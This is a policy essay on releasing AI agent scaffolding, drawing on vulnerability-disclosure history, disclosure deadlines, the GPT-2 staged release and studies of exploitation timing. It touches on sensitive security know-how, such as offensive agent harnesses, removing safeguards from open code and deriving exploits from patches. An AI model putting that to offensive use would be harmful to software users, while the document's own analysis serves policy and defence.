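# Lessons from Vulnerability Disclosure for Releasing AI Agent Scaffolding

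## Agent scaffolding, software flaws and the choice a builder faces

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, which developers call a scaffold or a harness, writes the model's instructions, runs the programs the model calls, keeps notes from one step to the next and stops when the work is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known scaffolds for programming. Researchers and hobbyists build many others, usually around a model someone else trained. A better scaffold can make the same model more capable, including at breaking into computers, so a person who builds a powerful one has to decide whether to publish it.

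People in computer security have argued over a similar choice since the early 1990s. Someone who discovers a flaw in a widely used program has to choose whom to tell, how much and when, because the details can help both attackers and the people who must fix it. That debate produced rules, deadlines and some measurements, and AI researchers began borrowing from it in 2019.

### What a scaffold does

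The formula "Agent = Model + Harness" became popular in early 2026 through a series of articles from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as the harness. Some writers use "scaffold" only for what a developer assembles before the model runs, such as the instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the program that then runs it all. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that this distinction doesn't hold in practice, because the running program keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. The two words are nearly interchangeable, but "harness" can confuse readers because, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes, it is also an older name for a suite of tests.

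Suppose the secretary of a gardening club has forty sets of minutes in a folder and asks an agent to list every decision about money. In the control loop that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the scaffold first assembles a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on the agent's purpose, the rules that apply, and the available tools and how to call them. It adds the secretary's request and any notes from earlier sessions, then sends all the text to the model. The model first responds with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names the search tool and the word "budget". The scaffold recognises the format, searches the folder, finds eleven files and adds their names to the conversation. It then calls the model again, and this time the model outputs a request to open one of the files.

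The cycle repeats for each file. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation grows too long, the scaffold compacts it by replacing older exchanges with a summary. It can also save the decisions found so far in a notes file, which serves as the agent's memory, so that next month's session starts from there. Eventually the model outputs the finished list with no tool call, and the loop ends without the model itself ever having touched the disk. The same loop can drive an agent for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their weak points. In that case, a company's network takes the place of the folder, and a network scanner takes the place of the file search.

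Writers disagree about how much checking the scaffold should do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves all reasoning to the model and holds that the harness should not second-guess the output. *What makes a harness a harness* recommends using ordinary code to compare the agent's claims with the actual state of things. For the gardening club, such a check might confirm that every decision on the list appears in one of the files. Checks like this can soon become unnecessary. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) observes that harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve, because newer models can do alone what older ones needed scaffolding to do.

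### What there is to publish

A builder can publish some parts of a scaffold and keep others.

| Part | In the gardening-club agent | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Search first, then open only the files that match | A direction to try, with all the building still to do |
| Written design | A description of the loop, the tools, the memory and the checks | Enough for a competent programmer to rebuild it, with trial and error |
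| Prompts | The system prompt and the tool descriptions | The builder's know-how in a form that fits into other scaffolds |
| Code | The programs that run the loop, compact the text and check the list | A working system, for anyone who can install it and has a model |
| Tool connections | The link to the folder and its search function | Reach: the things the agent can act on |
| Run logs | Every prompt, output and search result from a session | A record of what worked, what failed and how the agent recovered |
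| Results | "It found 31 of the 33 decisions" | Evidence that the job is possible, without the method |

The rows are not ranked by danger. Publishing even a bare result can carry risk, since Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, argued that showing what is possible is perhaps the most important step in developing a technology. Run logs can also be dangerous, because the log of a successful attack contains the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, expect low-skilled attackers to have more trouble using a publication that lacks code and tools. Unskilled defenders have the same trouble, though, and other people's follow-up work often makes the publication easier for everyone to use. Releasing a finished program while keeping its source code secret helps less than it once did, because language models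 can convert such a program back into source code, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone break its security. It may sit in a program for years before anyone notices. The person who finds it can report it to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software. The vendor then checks the report, writes a patch (a change that removes the flaw) and tests it. The finder can also report the flaw through a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC contacts the vendor, helps develop and test the patch where necessary, and helps notify other companies that ship the affected code. Meanwhile, everyone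 who knows of the flaw keeps it private, an arrangement called an embargo.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, describes two delays. The "patch gap" is the time between the release of a fix and a user installing it. An "upstream patch gap" can come before that, for example when a chip maker has fixed its driver but the phone makers that use the driver have not yet included the fix in their own updates.

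Attackers can act at any point in this process. They need an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, and if they have one before a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day. They may have found the flaw before the honest finder did, or they may find it independently during the embargo, which is called rediscovery. Even the patch helps them, since comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals what the vendor changed. An embargo therefore relies on nobody else finding the flaw before the patch is ready, and once the patch is released, users need to install it before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw.

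### Whom to tell, and when

Security researchers have taken three positions on what someone who finds a software flaw should do. Under non-disclosure, the finder tells nobody or only the vendor, and the details never become public. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw and its technical details at once. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a patch or a deadline.

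Full disclosure grew out of frustration with software vendors, many of which were not making patches at all when Scott Chasin started Bugtraq in November 1993. Anyone could post and discuss flaws on this mailing list. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of the period, credits the movement around the list with publicly pressuring vendors to fix their products. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999) gave the movement's case against keeping flaws secret. The person who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it, and exploits had sometimes surfaced between the report and the patch. Rauch, a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq by then, also cited a recent flaw in Microsoft's web server that left millions of machines open to attack. Attackers hit relatively few of them after the flaw was published. This is a single case from an advocate, and Rauch conceded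 that it is hard to say what would have happened had nobody published the flaw.

Critics replied that overworked administrators could not keep up with the volume of disclosures. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quotes the security engineer Marcus Ranum as saying that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. In practice, the two camps were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Bugtraq encouraged its members to warn vendors before posting, and Rauch counted people who did so as part of the movement, though today their conduct would count as coordinated disclosure.

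CERT/CC then turned the compromise into a fixed deadline. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), a message to Bugtraq, announced that from 9 October 2000 the center would publish each flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Active attacks could shorten the period, and a flaw that required a change to an established standard could lengthen it. Government Technology reported at the time that the center would still not publish exploits. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains the rule almost word for word, and argues that 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation and that a shorter one would not realistically help.

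Google's Project Zero settled on a 90-day disclosure deadline, which Google (2015) described as middle-of-the-road when it extended the deadline to the rest of the company. In 2021 the team moved to a "90+30" rule. If a vendor patched a flaw within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details, so that users had time to update (Willis, 2021). A patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If there was no patch, the team normally published the details on day 90.

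On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule, which many people still cite as the industry's standard, with "Full 90" (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, patched or not, with a few exceptions such as flaws already under attack. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich justifies the change by arguing that language models have made it faster to find flaws and to work back from a patch to an exploit, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy.

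Anthropic followed within days. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, a wait that Silvanovich has dropped. Anthropic also sets the deadline by severity, which Silvanovich rejects as a criterion because it has no bearing on how likely attackers are to find the flaw. All these deadlines rest on the belief that the threat of publication makes vendors patch sooner, which economists have since tested.

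### GPT-2 and the borrowed argument

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its day. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a technical paper and a small version with 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older security term for coordinated disclosure. In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with partners in AI and security. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. OpenAI paused between releases so that people could study each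 version and prepare for the next.

The critics also argued from computer security. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) justified it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* as threat modelling, the security practice of looking at a system from the adversary's point of view. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed several of the people involved, report that the team published because it believed malicious actors could easily build their own model, defenders need to know the attack, and secrecy is poor protection. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a similar case for releasing his team's model. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to replicate.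 Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in publishing software flaws often last only about a month, far less than OpenAI's.

Howard estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented hardware, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore give people at least a couple of months to prepare. Howard compared a sudden release to a zero-day and saw value in the delay, but remained undecided because withholding it would not stop a foreign government with a disinformation budget and would keep the model from small groups that might have built defences.

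When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also admitted that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could replicate such models without its help. The staged release had produced some useful evidence, including a survey by partners at Cornell University in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The lack of observed misuse over nine months is weaker evidence, because it could mean either that the delay worked or that there was never any danger. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded from the episode that both sides had relied too heavily on an analogy with software flaws.

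### The options

The builder of a scaffold can publish all of its code, prompts, tool connections and logs. Anyone can then check the work, improve it, defend against it or misuse it, and nobody can take it back. Happe and colleagues add that a malicious user can see from open code where the safeguards are and how to remove them.

Publishing the design of agent scaffolding without the code follows CERT/CC's old practice of describing flaws and leaving out the exploits. Withholding the code slows down readers who cannot build the scaffolding themselves.

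A staged release spreads publication over time. GPT-2 came in four sizes, so OpenAI could release them one at a time. A scaffold has no sizes, so its builder would have to stage it by part (results, then the design, then the code) or by audience. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) finds no standard length for the stages. It also describes a plan that failed when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access through its own servers.

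With gated access, only approved users get the tool, usually under conditions or monitoring. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with partners on these terms. A builder who runs the scaffold on a private server and lets users send it tasks can also keep the code private.

In a private review, outsiders examine the scaffold before it is public and advise on its release. It matters who picks the reviewers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors wouldn't have to fear losing access after an unflattering finding. Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, suggested that researchers study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to release the larger one.

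The builder can also withhold the scaffold. Happe and colleagues consider this the ethical course when a tool lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence, though they acknowledge that it contradicts the hacker community's tradition of full disclosure. Withholding the scaffold also deprives defenders of the tool and doesn't stop someone else from building the same thing, but it leaves every other option open for later. Most of the options can also be combined. In May 2019, for example, OpenAI was publishing one version of GPT-2, sharing two larger ones with partners and withholding the training code.

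## What publishing a flaw does to patching and to attacks

Whether a disclosure deadline helps depends on how vendors, attackers and users react to it. Economists modelled those reactions in the 2000s. Economists and computer scientists also measured some of the reactions, using patch records, decoy computers and data from antivirus software.

### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor infinite

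Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat disclosure as a game between a vendor and a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The coordinator sets a protected period, the time the vendor has before the flaw becomes public. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Users bear the harm from attacks until the patch arrives.

Without outside pressure, a vendor will patch a flaw later than is best for everyone overall. Patching quickly pulls engineers off other work, and the vendor bears that whole burden. Waiting also does harm, but the vendor bears only part of it, through lost sales and reputation, and its customers bear the rest.

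An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the published model, shows how a deadline can correct this. Suppose attackers do 1 unit of harm a day while the flaw is secret, because few of them have found it, and 9 units a day once it is public. A patch ends the harm. Releasing the patch on day t costs the vendor 900/t units, which is 30 units on day 30 and 10 on day 90. The vendor bears one ninth of the harm from attacks.

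With no deadline, the vendor patches on day 90, which minimises the cost of patching plus its own share of the harm, 900/t + t/9. A vendor that bore all the harm would minimise 900/t + t and patch on day 30.

If the flaw is already public, each extra day costs the vendor 1 unit (a ninth of 9) and saves it 900/t² units of patching cost. The saving is more than 1 unit before day 30 and less afterwards, so the vendor patches on day 30. If the deadline falls between day 30 and day 90, the vendor does best to patch on the deadline.

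| Deadline | Vendor patches | Harm from attacks | Cost of patching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 30 | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Day 15 | Day 30 | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| None | Day 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Immediate publication is the worst policy here. The vendor hurries, but users still face 30 days of attacks on a publicly known flaw. Permanent secrecy keeps the daily harm low, but the harm continues for 90 days. The 30-day deadline is better than both because the vendor patches in time to avoid the attacks that publication would bring. Arora and colleagues also conclude more generally that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that the coordinator should shorten the protected period to make the vendor patch sooner.

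This depends entirely on the vendor responding. Suppose the vendor has one engineer and will patch on day 90 regardless of any threat. A 30-day deadline then exposes users to 60 days of attacks on a public, unpatched flaw and raises the total to 580, compared with 100 with no deadline. The threat also weakens if attackers already know the flaw, because publication then adds little harm for the vendor to avoid. But publication then also does users little harm, and it may help them protect themselves, for instance by switching off the faulty feature.

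Later models put more weight on attackers and users. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game in which an update discloses the flaw it fixes, the hacker must spend resources to search for zero-days, and users decide whether an update is worth installing. Disclosure can be the best policy in this game only when searching takes few resources. A hacker who can easily find flaws will attack anyway, so the update helps them little. When searching takes more resources, the update helps the hacker more because it reveals a flaw without the search.

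Even a good disclosure deadline protects users only if the vendor patches the flaw and users install the patch before attackers can exploit it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that defenders have more to do, since an attacker needs only a working exploit, and argue that AI agents are making it harder for defenders to stay ahead.

### How vendors respond

Telang and Wattal found that software firms lose market value when flaws in their products become public, as cited in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006).

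Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether publicity also makes vendors patch sooner, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Using CERT/CC's records and the SecurityFocus database of flaws, they compared how quickly vendors patched flaws that had become public before a patch existed with how quickly they patched flaws that had not. They estimated that disclosure multiplies the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, a vendor with a 1 per cent chance of patching a private flaw each day would take 100 days on average, and raising that chance to 2.5 per cent would cut the average to 40 days.

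Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and they patched flaws disclosed by CERT/CC faster than those disclosed by others. Vendors may have taken CERT/CC seriously, or CERT/CC may have chosen flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway. The main result has a similar weakness, because flaws were not published at random and people may have been more willing to publish those already causing trouble. The study also measures what vendors do after a flaw is published, whereas a deadline is meant to make them act earlier, through the threat of publication. Still, this is the best direct evidence from the period that publicity speeds up patching, and the effect is large.

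### Attacks on decoy computers

Publishing a flaw to speed up patches is worthwhile only if it doesn't bring too many attacks in the meantime. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang model an attacker who sends k attacks to computers chosen at random. If a share n of the computers have the flaw, and a share θ of those have the patch, the attacker can expect k × n × (1 − θ) break-ins. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw and makes exploits easier to get, but it also lets users take precautions, which lowers n. A patch raises θ only as fast as users install it, while attackers can study it at once. Together, these effects could raise or lower the number of break-ins, so the researchers turned to data.

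The researchers used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate work, so any traffic that reaches them is suspect. The honeypots recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for the known signatures of attacks on each one. Because they searched afterwards, they could recognise attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

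In each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. The estimated effect of moving from one state to another depends heavily on the method. The figures below are changes in the number of attacks per host per day.

| Change in the flaw's status | Difference between plain averages | Comparison of changes over time | Regression with a baseline for each flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret to published, no patch | −0.10 | +0.74 | +0.11 |
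| Published to patched | −0.38 | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Secret to patched | −0.48 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

The plain averages compare different flaws with each other, and patched flaws may attract fewer attacks because they are older or less interesting targets. The middle method compares how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next. Nearly all of its 0.74 estimate comes from the first three of eight comparisons, and in the other five, the difference ranges from −0.31 to +0.15. The researchers put more trust in the regression, which compares each flaw with itself. In the regression, both publication and patching increase attacks.

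Arora and colleagues then added the time since publication and since the patch to their analysis, and the results changed again. Publication brought a burst of attacks that faded. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a secret one caused a spike followed by a slow decline. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when no patch existed, but after 16 days when the flaw and its patch appeared together. Arora and colleagues take this difference as a sign that attackers learn from patches.

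These results call for caution because only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attack. In the model with time effects, patching a public flaw reduces attacks by about 31 a day, which is hard to reconcile with plain averages of less than one. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they record attempts rather than successful attacks, so a rise in attacks on patched flaws could have done little damage.

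Averages are a poor guide here. Allodi (2015), in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation?*, analysed 75.7 million attacks on 374 exploited flaws from 2009 to 2012 and found that fewer than 10 per cent of the flaws accounted for more than 90 per cent of the attacks. In a sample with 44 attacked flaws, a few can determine the result. The honeypot data support the claim that attackers notice publications and patches, but they don't reliably measure how much either adds to attacks.

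### Zero-days before and after they became public

Honeypots are also unlikely to catch zero-day attacks, which are rare and usually aimed at chosen victims. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for these attacks in data from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. Symantec kept a history of the programs those computers had downloaded, harmless or not. They took files that Symantec later identified as exploiting known flaws and checked when each had first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

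They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. Some probably lasted longer, since the download history only began in February 2008. In 15 of the 18 cases, the malicious files reached at most 102 of the 11 million computers. The largest exceptions were a flaw that the Conficker worm exploited, at about 450,000 computers, and one that the Stuxnet worm exploited, at 1.5 million.

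After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws grew by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Attackers often repackage one exploit to get it past antivirus software, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains such a large rise. They think it more likely that other criminals copied exploits that had already worked.

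Part of the jump may come from a change in what the study counted. Before disclosure it counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterwards it counted detections by antivirus software, which could by then recognise the exploit. The study also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Patches often come out on the day of disclosure or soon after, so the figures can't separate the effect of the announcement from that of the patch. A flaw may also become public because attacks on it are spreading. These problems could easily explain a doubling in attacks, but a rise of several orders of magnitude is much harder to explain this way.

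Publication seems to have changed who was in danger. A few people had faced attacks they had almost no defence against, while many more faced attacks after publication, but antivirus software could recognise those later attacks and a patch was often available. The study can't show which situation was worse because it did not measure the damage per victim, and a spy inside one defence company might do more harm than a worm on ten thousand home computers.

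Attackers also plan around disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras report that buyers paid for some zero-day exploits in instalments, each due only if the flaw was still unpatched. In the two weeks before the flaw used in the 2011 attack on the security company RSA became public, attackers sent the exploit file to 15 organisations, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could. The Witty worm appeared in 2004, less than 48 hours after the flaw it exploited was disclosed, which led observers to suspect that its author already had a working exploit. Publishing a flaw therefore deprives attackers of an exploit they already have, though it may provoke them to use it first.

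Many attackers start work on a flaw only once it is public. Bilge and Dumitras found that, excluding zero-days, exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure for 42 per cent of the exploited flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Attackers have become much faster since.

### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) questioned whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. The usual justification is that each flaw researchers remove leaves one fewer for attackers to find. If so, the rate at which people find flaws in a given program should fall as fewer remain. Rescorla looked for this decline and could not rule out that the rate stays constant for long periods.

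One would expect a constant rate of discovery if the stock of flaws were enormous. Removing 50 flaws from a program that has 10,000 barely affects an attacker's search, while removing 50 from one that has 200 makes it noticeably harder. If the first case is typical, Rescorla argued, there is no reason to believe that disclosing flaws reduces the total damage from break-ins.

Rescorla explained the reasoning behind this in a mailing-list discussion of the paper. A flaw that an honest researcher finds and keeps secret does no harm until an attacker finds it too. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if p × S is greater than D, where p is the chance that attackers would find the flaw anyway, S is the harm they would do with it, and D is the harm that follows disclosure, mostly to people who patch late. For example, if S is 50 and D is 10, p must exceed 20 per cent.

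Another member of the list, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected that people who look for flaws tend to find the same ones, which would make p high. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Researchers have since tried to measure it. The objection also matters for depletion, because if attackers and honest researchers keep finding the same easy flaws, fixing them removes the ones attackers were most likely to use, even if thousands of obscure ones remain.

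In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found evidence of depletion in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. They studied 15 versions released over seven and a half years and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it, so that new flaws from new code would not hide a decline in the old ones. Reports of flaws in the oldest code fell over time, but slowly. The median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

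The two results are compatible. Rescorla did not find a decline, but that does not show there was none, and Bilge and Dumitras describe Rescorla's data as the more limited. OpenBSD is probably a favourable case, since its developers repeatedly review old code. A fall in reports might also mean that fewer people were looking. A well-maintained program can probably run low on flaws over many years, but there is little reason to expect this of all software. The benefit also comes from fixing the flaws, which a vendor can do without anyone publishing instructions for an attack.

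### The old arguments and the evidence

Scott Culp, then manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, made a well-known case against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). The worms Code Red and Nimda had just spread across the internet, and Culp argued that researchers had armed the worms' creators by publishing such instructions. He said administrators didn't need them, since they could install a patch without understanding the attack. He also argued that publication had not scared people into patching, because too few users had installed the patches that vendors released long before the worms appeared. Culp wanted researchers to stop publishing the instructions, but not to stop discussing flaws.

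Marcus Ranum, whose complaint about "script kiddies" came up earlier, later also questioned whether years of disclosure had made software any more secure.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, took the other side in *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure* (2000). He introduced the term "window of exposure" for the period during which a flaw puts users at risk, which ends only when they have all patched. Schneier accepted that publishing a flaw increases the danger for a time. But he argued that a secret flaw does the vendor very little harm, so the vendor has little reason to fix it, and that attackers may find it anyway, as Rauch had also argued.

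Schneier was right about vendors, since the estimate by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang fits the claim that publicity makes them patch sooner. The zero-days that attackers used for 312 days on average also show that secrecy can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. Attacks rose after disclosure, and the many new malicious files especially look much like the copying that Culp and Ranum complained of, so they were right about attackers. Rescorla and the OpenBSD study don't settle whether Ranum was right to doubt the long-term benefit.

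Both sides expected full disclosure to lead to more attacks. As Bilge and Dumitras point out, its supporters were counting on them, because attacks give vendors a reason to hurry. The two sides disagreed about whether faster patches were worth the additional attacks.

The studies are much less useful for judging Culp's actual proposal, which was to announce flaws but withhold the instructions for exploiting them. Testing it would require comparing flaws made public with exploit code against similar flaws made public without it. The honeypot study by Arora and colleagues recorded whether exploit code was available but found no clear effect, and it included so few attacked flaws that it was unlikely to detect one. CERT/CC's rule of publishing the flaw after a deadline and leaving out the exploit is therefore sensible given the evidence, though nobody had shown that leaving out the exploit saves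 users from attacks.

### When publication helps

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor to fix it, but also informs everyone else, including attackers. Publication helps only when it leads an identifiable party to make a fix that users then install, while attackers can use the information immediately.

Publicity can't hurry a vendor that no longer exists, so publishing a flaw in its product can help users only if they can protect themselves in some other way. Of the 328 flaws in the honeypot study, 77 had no patch, and some were in products whose vendors had gone out of business. Attackers targeted 20 per cent of the flaws in those abandoned products and 24 per cent of the flaws without a patch, compared with 14 per cent of all the flaws. These are raw percentages from a small sample, and they don't prove that the lack of a patch attracted the attackers. Publishing a scaffold, or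 anything else, can be justified by analogy with software flaws only if someone is able to make a fix.

Users' slowness to install patches is the other weak point. Bilge and Dumitras cite estimates that a typical Windows user of the time had to deal with 14 separate update mechanisms, and that more than 10 per cent of security patches were themselves faulty, so users had some reason to delay. But the delay makes a patch useful to attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang note that there would be little point in attacking a patched flaw unless many users were slow to install the patch. They called for vendors to distribute patches more efficiently, and observed that many vendors had begun to send out automatic updates.

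## How soon flaws are exploited now, and what that does to deadlines

In the honeypot study by Arora and colleagues, when a flaw and its patch became public together, the first attack came 16 days later on average. Security companies now publish much lower figures, the best known of which is negative. Each company measures the time between a different pair of events, so the figures need careful interpretation before anyone uses them to set a deadline.

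### What the figures measure

The negative figure comes from Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins for its clients. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the mean time to exploit in 2025 at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came on average a week before the vendor released a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The metrics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks, which probably involve more skilled attackers than the average break-in.

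VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures time to exploit from the day a flaw gets a public entry in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of known flaws, to the earliest evidence of an attack. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws for which such evidence first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96 per cent of them on or before the day of the entry, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the share fell to 23.43 per cent in the first half of 2026, but that the median time to exploit also fell, from 120 days to 80.

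The CVE date only approximates the day defenders learn of a flaw. Garrity notes that not every flaw exploited on the day its CVE entry appeared was a zero-day, and told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex than the date suggests (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) adds that the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is far above the median, so a minority of flaws must have taken much longer to be listed.

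| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | Patch release | First known attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE entry | First evidence of an attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7, median | Publication | Listing by CISA | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |

CISA lists a flaw only after attacks on it become known, so Rapid7's figure overstates how long attackers took. The figure would also fall if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers were no quicker.

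Rapid7's median of 5 days and VulnCheck's median of 120 days both describe 2025. The main reason for the gap is probably that VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers first exploited that year, while Rapid7 concentrated on severe flaws that had only just become public. VulnCheck also counts more flaws, with 884 in 2025 against the 245 that CISA added to its catalogue. The shorter figure is a better guide to how fast attackers move on a serious new flaw, and the longer one to how long an old flaw stays useful to them.

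### What a negative average means

The mean time from patch to first exploitation can be minus seven days even when the patch usually comes first. Suppose attackers first exploited seven of ten flaws 3, 5, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 days after their patches, and the other three 10, 30 and 120 days before theirs. The total is 90 minus 160, or minus 70 days, so the mean is minus seven. The median, however, is 6.5 days after the patch. Without the flaw exploited 120 days before its patch, the mean would be 5.6 days after the patch.

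Real zero-days can lower the mean by more than that. The 18 that Bilge and Dumitras found had been in use for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one such flaw offsets 31 flaws attacked ten days after the patch. The mean can therefore fall because investigators find more zero-days, or get better at recognising them, even if attackers who work from patches are no faster. Mandiant presents the fall as a sign that zero-day exploitation is accelerating. The three flaws its investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days, according to Help Net Security.

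The measure also records only the first attack on each flaw. One of those three flaws was in Microsoft's SharePoint server software. At least two groups exploited it before a patch existed, and at least three more did so afterwards. The average does not reflect the later attacks, which a user who patched at once would have avoided.

All these samples leave out the great majority of flaws, because nobody attacks them and so they have no time-to-exploit to measure. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws catalogued in 2025 by the end of that year. At that rate, the ten flaws in the example would come from a thousand, and the other 990 would not affect the mean.

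Victims of a zero-day patch only after the intruder is already inside, but Bilge and Dumitras found that these victims are usually few. Everyone else can still patch before they are attacked. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) therefore draws too much from the negative average when it infers that organisations now do all their patching after a break-in.

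A disclosure deadline cannot prevent zero-day attacks that begin before an honest finder reports the flaw, because the deadline runs from that report. A shorter deadline can at best end those attacks sooner.

### From patch to exploit

An attacker can often learn about a flaw from its patch. Suppose the old version of a booking website accepts a name of any length, and the new version rejects names longer than 200 characters. Anyone who compares the two can see the added check and guess that a very long name used to cause trouble. The attacker still has to work out what kind of trouble, whether it is useful, and how to cause it reliably on an unpatched computer.

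When a security fix is made to open-source software, anyone can read the change, often alongside the developer's explanation. When the source code is secret, an analyst has to compare the compiled programs from before and after the fix, where the one important difference may be among thousands of unrelated ones. Language models can do much of the tedious work in both cases, such as telling a security fix from routine changes, explaining unfamiliar code and trying one idea after another.

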